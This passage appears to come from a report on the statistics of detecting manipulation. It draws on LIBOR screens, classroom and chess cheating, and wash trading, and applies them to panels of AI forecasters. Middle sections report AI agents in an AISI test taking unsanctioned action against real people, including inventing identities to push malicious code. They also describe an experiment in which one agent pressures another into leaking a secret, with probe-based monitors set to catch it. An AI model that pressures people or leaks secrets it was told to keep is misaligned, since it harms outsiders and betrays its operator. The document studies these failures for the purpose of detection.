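variance on a day = sum of (quote − that day's mean)² / (number of banks − 1)

The idea is that banks stop responding to differences in their own costs once they have agreed on a number. In the eight-bank example, the honest quotes have a variance of 6 squared basis points, and the single false quote lowers it only to 5.1. The screen is therefore better suited to detecting coordination across most of a panel than to detecting one manipulator.

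Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues (2012), in *Libor Manipulation?*, tested the Journal's suspicion on the one-month dollar rate. They compared LIBOR with other short-term rates, and individual quotes with swap prices and the banks' market values, over three periods: January 1 to August 8, 2007; August 9, 2007 to April 16, 2008; and April 17 to May 30, 2008. They found some anomalous quotes, and in the first period the variance between banks was not statistically different from zero, according to the working-paper version, *Libor manipulation*. They still concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with material manipulation of the rate.

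Youle gives a plausible innocent explanation for near-identical quotes, which is that the banks looked similarly risky before the crisis, so their borrowing costs may really have been almost the same. For the three-month dollar rate, the gap between the upper and lower trimming points averaged 3.4 basis points in the pre-crisis part of Youle's data, 17 between August 2007 and August 2008, and 48 in the five months from September 2008. A variance screen with a fixed threshold would therefore have flagged the calm years rather than the crisis, when the evidence that banks understated their costs is strongest.

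In *How Far Can Screens Go in Distinguishing Explicit from Tacit Collusion?* (Abrantes-Metz and Metz, 2012), two members of the original team describe two anomalies, a LIBOR that hardly moved for nearly a year and almost unanimous quotes. Unanimity might come from an explicit agreement, from banks silently following each other, or from each bank acting independently. Abrantes-Metz and Metz argue that a screen can sometimes help distinguish these explanations, but that market data alone can never be final proof of illegal behaviour.

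### Quotes that stop at the trimming point

The eight-bank table also suggests a more specific test. Quoting 3.00 lowers the rate no further than quoting 3.01 does, so a bank that wants to limit its lie should stop at 3.01, the second-lowest quote among its peers. On the 16-bank panel, the equivalent stopping point is the fourth-lowest of the other 15 quotes. In the model that Snider and Youle developed, the best quote for a manipulator is

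quote = true cost + (*v* / 8*δ*) × *G*

Here *v* is what the bank gains if LIBOR rises (negative if it wants a lower rate), *δ* is how quickly the expected cost of misreporting grows, and *G* is the chance that the quote will be one of the eight that count. Once a quote is sure to be excluded from the average, *G* is zero and a bigger lie brings no benefit. Manipulators who want a lower rate should therefore bunch at the fourth-lowest quote, leaving a gap just below it. A bank that only wants to look sound has no particular reason to choose that quote.

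Youle estimated how much bunching honest banks would produce by fitting a model that predicted each bank's three-month dollar quote from all the banks' recent quotes. In the model, similar banks can move together over the long run, but no bank has a reason to follow whichever one is fourth-lowest that day. The table shows the share of quotes that were less than one basis point below the fourth-lowest quote from the other banks.

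| Period | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 – July 2007 | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| August 2007 – August 2008 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| September 2008 – January 2009 | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| February – September 2009 | 7.8% | 6.2% |
| October 2009 – January 2011 | 10.8% | 10.7% |

Many of the missing quotes were at the fourth-lowest quote or just above it, as the model of manipulation predicts. The test was much less successful at identifying which banks manipulated. In simulations of 500 trading days in which 12 of the 16 banks sometimes manipulated, a version designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate flagged a manipulating bank in 42 to 60% of runs and an honest bank in 11 to 29%. When an honest bank happens to be at the trimming point, manipulators move next to it, and the quotes don't show which bank moved. The test also couldn't establish collusion. Some banks seemed to push the rate up while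 others pushed it down, and the groups kept changing, which Youle considers more consistent with separate episodes than with one large cartel.

### How far did the rate move?

Later models estimate what the rate would have been without manipulation. Youle's model estimates that the dollar rate was close to its undistorted level before the crisis and eight basis points too low afterwards, up to 2009. This estimate covers only the effect of trading profits. The small distortion before the crisis is compatible with the strong bunching of quotes in that period, because a bank can move the rate very little when its peers' quotes are nearly identical, and attempts to move it in opposite directions partly cancel out.

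*Motives and Consequences of Libor Strategic Reporting* (Bonaldi, 2023) estimates both motives together for the three-month dollar rate from September 2007 to December 2010. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, LIBOR was at least 25 basis points too low on average, mainly because banks wanted to look creditworthy. Bonaldi finds no evidence of manipulation before September 2007.

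The figure of 25 depends on assuming that all the banks had the same average borrowing cost over time. If some were riskier than others, the model could count an honest difference as misreporting. Bonaldi also tried a version without this assumption, using an outside measure of common costs. Its results still point to the desire to look sound as the main motive, but it can't be used to estimate how far the rate moved.

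### What the internal messages added

In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to US and British authorities, who published extracts from its messages. Traders had asked for both high and low quotes, mostly for one-month and three-month dollar LIBOR, from at least early 2005 until at least 2009. They also made many attempts to influence Euribor. On March 13, 2006, a submitter replied to a trader, "I am going 90 although 91 is what I should be posting." The difference was one basis point, far too small for an outlier rule to detect.

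The British regulator examined about 100 requests and found that the bank's quotes were consistent with them about 70% of the time. Some quotes would have matched by chance, so this does not mean that 70% of the requests changed a quote.

The statistical studies and the Barclays findings cover different things:

| Evidence | Rate | Dates | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrantes-Metz and colleagues | One-month dollar | January 2007 – May 2008 | Odd quotes, but no material manipulation of the rate |
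| Youle, bunching | Three-month dollar | January 2005 – January 2011 | Quotes gathered at the trimming points |
| Bonaldi | Three-month dollar | September 2007 – December 2010 | Rate too low, mainly to look sound |
| Barclays, trader requests | Dollar LIBOR and Euribor | Early 2005 – at least 2009 | Attempts to move rates up and down |
| Barclays, management instructions | Dollar LIBOR | From September 2007 | Low quotes to avoid bad publicity |

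Abrantes-Metz and colleagues' conclusion is consistent with the traders' messages. They asked whether the rate had moved materially, while regulators could punish an attempt whether or not it worked. Their data also ended before Lehman's failure, when Bonaldi's estimated distortion was largest. The messages support the bunching test's central idea, since some traders explicitly asked for quotes that the trimming would exclude.

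### Convictions that did not last

The best-known British criminal trials could not have provided true labels for testing what the screens found in the dollar rate, because they concerned other rates. Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader, was convicted by a jury in 2015 in a case about yen LIBOR, according to SteelEye's *UK Supreme Court Overturns Tom Hayes LIBOR and Carlo Palombo EURIBOR Conviction*. The Independent's *Traders found guilty of rigging interest rates have convictions quashed* gives the period as 2006 to 2010. Carlo Palombo of Barclays was convicted in 2019 on charges over Euribor between 2005 and 2009.

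On July 23, 2025, the UK Supreme Court quashed both convictions in *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)*. It held that a bank's borrowing rate was a matter of opinion, and that a submitter typically had to choose from a range of figures that could all be true answers. A quote was therefore false only if it did not represent the submitter's actual opinion, and the jury had to decide whether it did. The judge at Hayes's trial had told the jury that any quote influenced by trading advantage could not be genuine. Hayes admitted asking for helpful figures within the range but denied seeking any that the submitters did not believe, so this instruction prevented the jury from considering his defence.

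A submitter might consider any rate from 3.02% to 3.05% fair and pick 3.02% because a trader asked for a low figure. The other banks' quotes can't reveal that request. A message could prove that the trader influenced the choice, but not that the submitter thought 3.02% was wrong. The Barclays message of March 2006 is more informative because the submitter wrote down both the rate posted and the rate that should have been posted.

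The Supreme Court also found ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted Hayes, but prosecutors decided against retrials. In October 2026, the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of five more former Barclays employees, whose juries had received almost identical instructions, as AP reports in *5 traders jailed for rigging key interest rates have their convictions quashed*. Two days later it quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty. According to Ridley's Reuters report, *Un tribunal londonien annule la condamnation pour manipulation des taux d'intérêt*, British prosecutors had charged 20 people over LIBOR and Euribor. Eleven were acquitted and nine convicted, but eight of those convictions have now been quashed.

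A researcher who used these convictions to test a detector would have had nine confirmed manipulators in 2019 but only one in October 2026, even though the quotes were the same. Relabelling the other eight as honest would also be a mistake, because an unfair trial leaves open whether the defendant manipulated quotes.

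## How common is manipulation, and how many flags are false alarms?

Regulators had already shown that some banks misreported by the time Youle and Bonaldi published their LIBOR studies. A tester with a new panel of AI models has no comparable evidence of manipulation. The base rate of manipulation might be one in ten or one in ten thousand, and it largely determines whether a flag is more likely to be right or wrong.

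### Measured base rates

One of the most careful estimates comes from Chicago schools. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for teachers and administrators who had tampered with their pupils' standardised tests. They ranked each classroom on two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year. The other was suspicious answers, such as many pupils giving the same unlikely answers to consecutive questions.

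Honest classrooms sometimes show extreme score changes or suspicious answers, so Jacob and Levitt measured how often the two occurred together. Over most of the range, the share of classrooms with extreme score changes rose only slightly as the answers became more suspicious, but it rose sharply among the classrooms with the most suspicious answers. Without cheating, the slight rise should have continued, so Jacob and Levitt took the excess above it as their estimate of cheating.

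They tested the method by shuffling pupils into imaginary classrooms, where it correctly found no cheating. When they altered real answer sheets by correcting three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught the change only 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught fewer than 60% of cases. Their estimate of cheating is therefore probably too low, and it also leaves out subtler cheating, such as giving pupils extra time.

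Chess.com uses a similar idea to estimate how many players cheat in Titled Tuesday, its regular prize event for players with official titles. According to TarjeiJS's *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, the site counts the players who do better than expected and subtracts the number that luck alone would produce. This estimate leaves out cheats who stay within the normal range.

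The only site-wide figure is the number of accounts the site closes, which was 152,000 in January 2026 according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026). That figure omits undetected cheats and includes any honest players whose accounts the site closed by mistake. It may also count some people more than once, since a banned player can open another account. *Breaking Down 100,000 Closures a Month* reports that nearly 40% of closed accounts are at most two weeks old.

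*Wash trading* means buying and selling without taking a real position, to make a market look busier than it is. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, searched for it on Polymarket, where people bet on events by trading contracts through anonymous accounts called wallets. Each wallet gets a score:

score = ½ × (own tendency to close positions + average score of its trading partners)

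Both terms run from 0 to 1, and the averages give more weight to larger trades. An honest dealer might always close its positions but trade with ordinary customers who average 0.4, so it scores 0.7. A wallet that always closes its positions and trades only with others like itself scores 1. The method flags a trade if both wallets score above a threshold. It sets this threshold between 0.8 and 0.99 for each market so that flagged wallets trade as little as possible with the rest.

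Sirolly and colleagues stress that they have no ground truth, and their paper had not been peer-reviewed when Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) covered it. Their method can miss blatant cases. It did not flag the trades of a wallet that sold 12,000 shares to three partners and bought them back 280 times within hours, using three new partners each time. Estimates also differ between methods. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs estimated that about a third of the volume on Polymarket's presidential election market was probably wash trading. Sirolly and colleagues' estimate for election markets is 17%, but it covers more markets and a longer period.

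The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 of one of its tests of AI agents' hacking ability. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code.

| Unit | Estimated rate | Method | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago classrooms, per year | 3.4–5.6% | Excess of classrooms with both signs of cheating | Too low |
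| Players in a Titled Tuesday event | Usually under 2% | Surplus of players who did better than expected | Probably too low |
| Active Chess.com users, January 2026 | 0.52% | Accounts closed for cheating | Unclear, but misses undetected cheats |
| Polymarket volume, November 2022 – October 2025 | Nearly 25% | Network of trades | Unclear |
| Polymarket wallets, same period | 14% | Network of trades | Too high as a share of people, since one person can run many wallets |
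| Agent runs in one AISI test | 8% (10 of 122) | Automated and expert review of transcripts | Too high for ordinary use |

The estimated rate of cheating depends as much on whether it covers a single test or a whole year as on the method used. Chicago pupils took four tests each year, and on any one of them, cheating occurred in only an estimated 1.1 to 2.1% of classrooms. Using the annual figure as the base rate for a single test would overestimate cheating by a factor of two or three.

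The rates behind AISI's average of 8% also differ greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of the 43 it took part in (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one in 35, and the other five models for none in 44. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

### Why these rates don't transfer to AI panels

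No one seems to have measured how often AI forecasts or ratings are manipulated. AISI counted attacks on outsiders, not answers that someone had changed to influence a result. It had also given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and a faulty prompt made some agents believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

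Rates from staged experiments are even less useful as base rates, because the experimenter chooses them. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one AI agent press another to reveal a secret, such as an access token, that its operator had told it never to share. The second agent leaked the secret in 38 of the 89 episodes with pressure (43%) and in none of the 19 episodes in which nobody asked for it. The overall leak rate was 35%, and it would have been lower if Raghav had run more episodes without pressure.

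Base rates also change with incentives. In 1996 Chicago began to put schools with low reading scores on probation, and soon afterwards stopped promoting pupils who failed the tests. Jacob and Levitt found that cheating then rose in low-scoring classrooms but not in average or better ones. For a classroom one standard deviation below average, probation raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the end of automatic promotion raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%.

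Polymarket's rate changed much faster. Wash trading reached nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and was back at about 20% in early October. Trading was free and anonymous, and many users hoped the company would reward active wallets with a new cryptocurrency. The base rate of manipulation in AI forecasts would probably also depend on who could profit from changing them, so a rate from a research benchmark might be a poor guide to the rate among forecasts that move a market.

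### Estimating a base rate from the flags themselves

A tester who knows how a rule performs can estimate the base rate without identifying a single manipulator. The rule flags some manipulated outputs and some honest ones, so

share flagged = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate

which gives

base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

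If a rule catches 80% of manipulated outputs, wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and flags 7% of all outputs, then an estimated 2/75 of outputs, or about 2.7%, are manipulated. This is a simpler version of the surplus that Chess.com counts.

When manipulation is rare, small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate change the estimate a lot. If the false-alarm rate is really 6%, the estimated base rate drops to 1.4%, and at 7% it drops to zero. Almost all the flags come from honest outputs, so slightly underestimating the false-alarm rate can make manipulation look much more common than it is. The number of false alarms also varies by chance. A rule with a 5% false-alarm rate will typically flag between 36 and 64 of 1,000 honest outputs.

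### From the base rate to precision

Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are right:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The table applies it to two rules. The lenient one detects 80% of manipulated outputs and flags 5% of honest ones, and the strict one detects 50% and flags 0.5%.

| Base rate | Precision, lenient rule | Precision, strict rule |
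|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 14% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 9% |

With 10,000 outputs and a base rate of 1%, 100 outputs are manipulated. The lenient rule catches 80 of them but also flags 495 honest outputs, while the strict rule catches 50 and flags about 50 honest ones. The strict rule therefore misses 30 more manipulated outputs but raises about 445 fewer false alarms.

Most flags are correct only if the odds of manipulation, before any test, are higher than the false-alarm rate divided by the detection rate. For the lenient rule, the base rate must be above 5.9%, and every estimate for Chicago classrooms is lower than that. If the rule worked equally well in both settings, between 36% and 49% of its flags would be correct in Chicago classrooms, and about 8% of its flags would be correct among Chess.com's active users.

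Raghav's experiment shows the same effect in real data. Raghav used a probe of the model's internal activations to predict whether an agent was about to leak the secret. The probe's threshold was set to flag 5% of an agent's calls (single requests to the model) when nobody was pressing for the secret. On the test episodes, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks (82%) and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. Yet only 24% of its flags were right, because only 38 of 1,825 calls contained a leak. If one call in 1,000 contained a leak, only 1.5% of flags would be right at the same rates.

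Between March 2023 and March 2024, 674 players in Chess.com's Titled Tuesday event did significantly better than expected at least once. Chess.com later closed the accounts of 3.6% of them (about 24) for cheating in the event. It also closed the accounts of 0.7% (about 26) of the 3,666 players who never overperformed. If the closures are taken as correct, flagging overperformance would have caught 48% of the cheats and flagged 15% of honest players, with a precision of 3.6%. Chess.com notes in its own report that natural variation can explain overperformance.

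The true figures could be better or worse, because some cheaters surely kept their accounts and players who do unusually well may get more scrutiny. But a test based only on results would have missed about half of the players the site caught.

### Thousands of tests at once

Suppose nine honest models each answer 1,000 questions, and the tester uses a rule with a 1% false-alarm rate. The rule will falsely flag about 90 of the 9,000 answers. If someone had manipulated ten of the answers and the rule detected eight, the tester would have to find those eight among about 98 flags.

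The tester could make the rule so strict that it will probably never flag an honest answer. Dividing 5% by the number of tests (the *Bonferroni correction*) keeps the chance of even one false flag below 5%. Here that means a false-alarm rate of about one in 180,000 for each answer. Such a rule would catch only the most extreme manipulation.

A more practical aim is to limit the proportion of flags that are false. The *false discovery rate* is the average value of that proportion over many uses of a method, and it counts as zero when there are no flags. A common way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. It starts with a *p*-value for each rater, the probability that an honest rater would have a record at least as unusual. The tester sorts the *p*-values from lowest to highest and gives each one a limit:

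limit = target rate × rank / number of raters

The procedure finds the largest *p*-value that is within its own limit, then flags that rater and every rater with a lower *p*-value. Here are the seven lowest *p*-values from an invented panel of ten raters, with a target rate of 10%. The other three are above 0.5.

| Rank | *p*-value | Limit | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.02 | yes |
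| 3 | 0.032 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.05 | no |
| 6 | 0.090 | 0.06 | no |
| 7 | 0.410 | 0.07 | no |

The third rater is flagged even though its *p*-value is above its own limit, because the fourth rater's is within its limit. A cutoff of *p* < 0.10 for every rater would have flagged six, and the Bonferroni correction only two.

If all ten raters were honest, an average of 0.38 of them would have a *p*-value of 0.038 or lower. Four raters do, so at most about 0.38/4, or 9.5%, of those flags should be false. Flagging six raters instead would raise the estimate to 0.9/6, or 15%. The tester doesn't need to know the base rate in advance, because the number of low *p*-values reflects it.

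The 10% is an average, and the share of false flags in a particular list can be much higher. If every rater is honest, the procedure will still flag someone 10% of the time, and every flag will be false. The limits also become very strict when manipulation is rare. With 9,000 answers, an answer can be flagged alone only if its *p*-value is below 0.000011.

### Finding annotators who always click left

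*False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to annotators who compare two items on a screen and choose one. Some favour the item on the left or right, whatever it shows, because they are tired or want to be paid for little work.

According to the study, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is known to work when the tests are independent. The study uses a different method that allows for dependence. The model has a position-bias variable for each annotator. The method gives each of these variables a decoy, or *knockoff*, which has the same correlations with the other variables but cannot reflect a real bias. Variables then enter the model one at a time, strongest first. An unbiased annotator's real variable and knockoff are equally likely to enter first, so the number of knockoffs that enter early estimates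 how many flags would be false. If 20 real variables and two knockoffs pass a threshold, the estimated false discovery rate is 10%.

In simulations with 100 unbiased annotators and 50 biased ones, a target of 10% gave an actual rate between about 10 and 13%. The method found at least 48 of the 50 biased annotators on average. This was a favourable test, since a third of the annotators were biased.

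The share of annotators flagged in real datasets varied widely. When people judged which of two faces was older, the method flagged 17 of 94 annotators, or 18%. When they judged which of two texts was harder to read, it flagged 6 of 346, or 1.7%. There was no independent record of who was biased, so the false discovery rate could not be checked. But the lists look plausible. For example, one flagged annotator in the age task had chosen the left-hand face in all 63 comparisons.

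In the reading task, two annotators clicked left on all six pairs, but only one was flagged. The flagged annotator's choices matched the ranking derived from everyone's answers on three pairs, while the other's matched on five. Clicking left every time was therefore not enough for a flag without some disagreement with peers.

A third task, on image quality, shows that even a correct flag need not mean manipulation. All 20 annotators flagged for one of the images had either clicked left almost every time or favoured the left. Xu and colleagues traced this to the website, which selected the left button by default, so people in a hurry could accept it.

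### Why a 1% rule may not flag 1%

All of these calculations depend on the false-alarm rate, which often comes from a theoretical distribution. That rate will be too low if extreme honest answers are more common than the theory predicts. If gaps follow a normal distribution, one in 370 will be more than three standard deviations from the average. Real gaps may have *heavy tails*, meaning that extreme values are more common. With the *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example, the figure is one in 72.

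The error is much larger for stricter thresholds. Under the normal distribution, one honest gap in 1.7 million exceeds five standard deviations, compared with about one in 310 under the heavy-tailed distribution. A tester who raises the threshold to be safe could therefore report odds that are wrong by a factor of several thousand.

False alarms can also come in clusters. If the nine honest models' 9,000 answers are independent, a 1% rule will flag 90 of them, give or take about 9. Now suppose the answers form 900 groups of ten, perhaps because each group concerns the same news story, and a group's answers are either all flagged or all passed. The average is still 90, but the count now typically varies by about 30. Someone who assumed independence would see 150 flags as overwhelming evidence of manipulation, although that count is only two standard deviations above the average.

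In Raghav's experiment, episodes in which the agent never leaked the secret had a median of 23 tested calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, about 69% of those episodes would contain at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because the flags were concentrated in fewer episodes. A monitor that stopped the agent at every flag would still have interrupted most of the agents that kept the secret.

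A rule that works in one setting may fail in another. The collusion probe in the earlier committee experiment was meant to flag 1% of honest groups, but flagged up to 28% of them when the test conditions changed. Raghav found that a stricter threshold, meant to stop about 5% of the agents that never leaked, stopped 29% of them when it was set on the probe's training episodes.

Ordinary changes to a prompt or task can have this effect too. When an agent had just read the secret and was about to share it, Raghav's probe raised a flag at least 97% of the time, whether or not sharing was allowed. At other moments it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. The probe would produce far more than 5% false alarms if it were moved to a job in which agents often share such information legitimately.

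### Setting a threshold on honest outputs

A safer approach is to measure how far honest outputs really lie from the consensus. The tester collects a set of outputs known to be honest, calculates each one's outlier score, and sorts the scores. If there are *n* of them and the tester uses the *k*-th highest as the threshold, a new honest output has the following chance of exceeding it:

false-alarm rate = *k* / (*n* + 1)

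With 999 honest outputs and the tenth-highest score as the threshold, the false-alarm rate is 1%. This works for any distribution, including heavy-tailed ones, but the new output must come from the same conditions as the old ones, so the models, prompts, subjects and panel size should match. When a developer updates a model, the tester needs to collect new honest outputs and reset the threshold. If honest outputs come in clusters, the tester should count clusters instead of single outputs.

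Setting and checking a low false-alarm rate both take a lot of honest data. With 99 honest outputs, the lowest rate this formula can give is 1%. A rule with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of 300 new honest outputs. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 3,000 honest outputs with no flags. Raghav's strict threshold was set on the same episodes used to test it, and only 51 of those had no leak, so its false-alarm rate of one in twenty is based on two or three episodes.

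It can also be hard to know that the outputs used for calibration are honest. If ten of 1,000 supposedly honest outputs are manipulated, they may well have the ten highest scores. A threshold meant to flag 1% of honest outputs would then be too high to catch similar manipulation. The best calibration data come from cases where nobody had a reason or an opportunity to interfere, such as old questions put to a copy of the model that the tester runs privately.

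### Accusing a chess player

Chess has faced these problems for years. A phone can now play better than any human, and cheating online is easy. According to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the site analysed about 20 million games a day in early 2025. A test that wrongly flagged one honest game in a million would still flag about 20 honest games a day.

Suppose that 0.5% of players cheat and that a federation wants to be 99% sure before it punishes anyone. The odds of guilt have to rise from 1:199 to 99:1, so the evidence must be about 19,700 times as likely from a cheater as from an honest player. A test that catches half of all cheaters can therefore flag at most one honest player in 39,400. If honest players' scores are normally distributed, the threshold is just over four standard deviations above their average. Such a small probability is hard to trust if the distribution has heavy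 tails, because more honest players would then score above the threshold.

Supporting evidence makes the required false-alarm rate more realistic. If a player also does something that cheats are 20 times as likely to do as honest players, and that is independent of the playing statistics, a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,000 is low enough for the test. The next step after a flag should therefore be to look for another kind of evidence, rather than to calculate a more extreme statistic from the same games.

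A recent chess case shows that treating statistics as accusations can lead to formal complaints. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026), from the ethics commission of the International Chess Federation, sets out two complaints against former world champion Vladimir Kramnik over his public posts about suspected cheating. The complaints allege that he relied mainly on winning streaks, move accuracy, and performance ratings, which estimate how strongly someone played in an event. Kramnik denies accusing anyone. He says his statistics are reliable, that he offered them for independent review, and that publishing accurate figures is not an accusation.

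The federation's Fair Play Commission consulted several experts. They considered accuracy and performance ratings unreliable as proof of misconduct and urged great care with winning streaks. One of them, David Smerdon, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were consistent with normal variation.

Long streaks are surprisingly common among strong players who play a lot. Imagine someone who wins 90% of their games. The chance of winning the next 45 in a row is only 0.9%. But in 10,000 games, this player should have about nine separate streaks of at least 45 wins:

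10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 8.7

The factor of 0.1 is there because a new streak can only start after a game the player did not win. Someone who picked one of these streaks out of the record and calculated the probability of that streak alone would find it very suspicious. The same could happen to a tester who searched an AI model's history for its strangest week.

False suspicion can do serious harm. One of the players concerned, David Navara, reported trouble sleeping, panic attacks, suicidal thoughts and a 68-point drop in his rapid chess rating. FIDE's disciplinary code treats reckless or manifestly unfounded accusations of cheating as an offence.

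### What each mistake costs

An AI model has no reputation to defend, but a false accusation can still hurt its developer, interrupt useful work, or remove a good forecaster from a panel. How sure a tester needs to be depends on how this compares with the cost of letting manipulation through. Let *F* be the cost of acting against an honest output and *M* the cost of missing a manipulated one. Acting is worthwhile if

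probability of manipulation > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A score can be high enough to justify a quiet check but far too low to justify a penalty. If a missed manipulation would cost $9,900 and asking the model again costs $100 in staff time, the tester should ask again whenever the probability of manipulation is above 1%. If a public accusation against an honest developer would do 19 times as much harm as a miss, the tester should make one only if the probability is above 95%.

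For this reason, Raghav suggests monitoring agents with two thresholds. Crossing the low one would send a single call for review, and crossing the high one would stop the agent. When Raghav set the high threshold to stop about one in twenty of the agents that never leaked, it caught only 26% of those that did.

The choice between the earlier rules also depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. With 10,000 outputs and a base rate of 1%, the lenient rule prevents 30 more misses than the strict one but causes about 445 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, it prevents only three more misses and causes about 450 more false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than about 150 times as bad.

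## What further evidence can confirm or clear a flagged output?

The easiest way to follow up the 40% forecast in the invented panel is to ask the same member again. If ten new answers average 13%, the original was probably a chance draw. If all ten are near 40%, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but the cause could still be a fault, different information, an honest difference of view or manipulation. Further checks can rule out some of these causes, but no single check can rule out all of them.

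### Asking again, and in other words

Reviewers should repeat the query in new sessions, preferably from another account or through another server, because some faults persist. During Anthropic's routing error, for example, asking again from the same account would often have reproduced the bad answer. If the answer no longer differs from its peers on another route, the cause is probably the service and not the model's judgement.

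Rewording the question tests how the member reads it. Suppose "by the end of 2027" produces a forecast of 40% and "before January 1, 2028" produces 12%. The phrases mean the same thing, so at least one forecast reflects the wording and not the event. If the gap between the member and its peers remains after repeats and rewording, it is stable, but it could still come from manipulation. A standing instruction to answer 40% would produce a stable gap, as would a planted article that turns up in every search.

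### Asking a logically related question

A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used rules like this to test answers that nobody could verify. A violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but doesn't show which.

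Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure how serious a violation is by how much money a trader could make from it. Their simplest test, the negation check, asks for the probability of an event and, separately, for the probability that it won't happen. Suppose a forecaster answers 50% and 60%, which add up to 110%. If these were prices in a betting market, a trader could push them down to about 45% and 55% and make a profit whatever happened. With *p* for the event and *q* for its opposite,

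guaranteed profit = −2 × ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

The profit is zero when *p* and *q* add up to one. For answers of 50% and 60%, it is 0.01, or about one cent in a market with a $1 subsidy, and Paleka and colleagues count 0.01 or more as a failure. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 100%.

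The panel member that gave the event 40% should give the opposite event 60%. If it gives 88% instead, the guaranteed profit is 0.11, and its second answer implies a 12% chance of the original event, which matches the panel. Something has affected one answer and not the other, which gives the tester a specific difference to investigate.

Honest models fail this check so often that a failure is weak evidence of manipulation. When Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, it failed on 58% of the pairs they built from questions on prediction sites. At that rate, a failure could multiply the odds of manipulation by at most 1.7 (1/0.58), even if every manipulated forecast failed.

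Newer forecasters still give inconsistent probabilities. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with a news search on ForecastBench questions. Its mean squared error on the negation check was 0.047, which means its probabilities for an event and its negation typically missed a total of 100% by about 22 points. Averaging ten runs reduced violations by 42% for sets of outcomes whose probabilities should add up to 100%. Averaging would have reduced pure noise by at least two thirds, so much of the inconsistency was systematic.

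*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most models were very consistent across the possible outcomes of a single event. This consistency may depend on whether a model sees the related questions together and can adjust its answers to fit, so a tester should ask them in separate sessions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes work in which training forecasters on real outcomes reduced inconsistencies, even though that was not the goal. Testers therefore have to measure how often an honest model fails these checks using its current version.

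Passing the consistency check does not clear a forecaster, because one that always answers 50% passes, and so does a dishonest one that changes both answers consistently. Yuan and colleagues could make forecasts perfectly consistent by having an untrained language model reconcile them, but the Brier score got 4% worse. A model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast improved the score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the reasoning. When two answers conflict, the tester should therefore read the reasons given for each before deciding which to doubt.

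### Asking questions with known answers

Trusted items and recently resolved questions can show whether a member is bad at the task. If its errors on these are as large as its differences from its peers on open questions, the likely explanation is poor skill or a general fault. Those explanations become less likely if it does as well as its peers on these and differs from them only on certain open questions.

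Checking a flagged model's forecasts against outcomes takes more than a few questions. Suppose the model gives an event a 40% chance, the consensus of its peers is 12%, and the event does not happen. That outcome is only about 1.5 times as likely if 12% was right (0.88/0.60). If the consensus probability is right each time, it takes about 16 independent questions with the same gap before the outcomes typically favour the consensus by 20 to 1. The questions must have resolved after the model's training data ends, and the model's search tool must not be able to find the outcomes.

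Trusted items should match the open questions in subject and form so that the member can't recognise them. Even then, they may miss rare manipulation. A member that lies on a random 5% of questions has a 36% chance of answering 20 trusted items without lying, and a tester needs 59 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie. If the member lies only about one company's share price, adding more trusted items on other subjects won't reveal it.

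### Changing only who benefits

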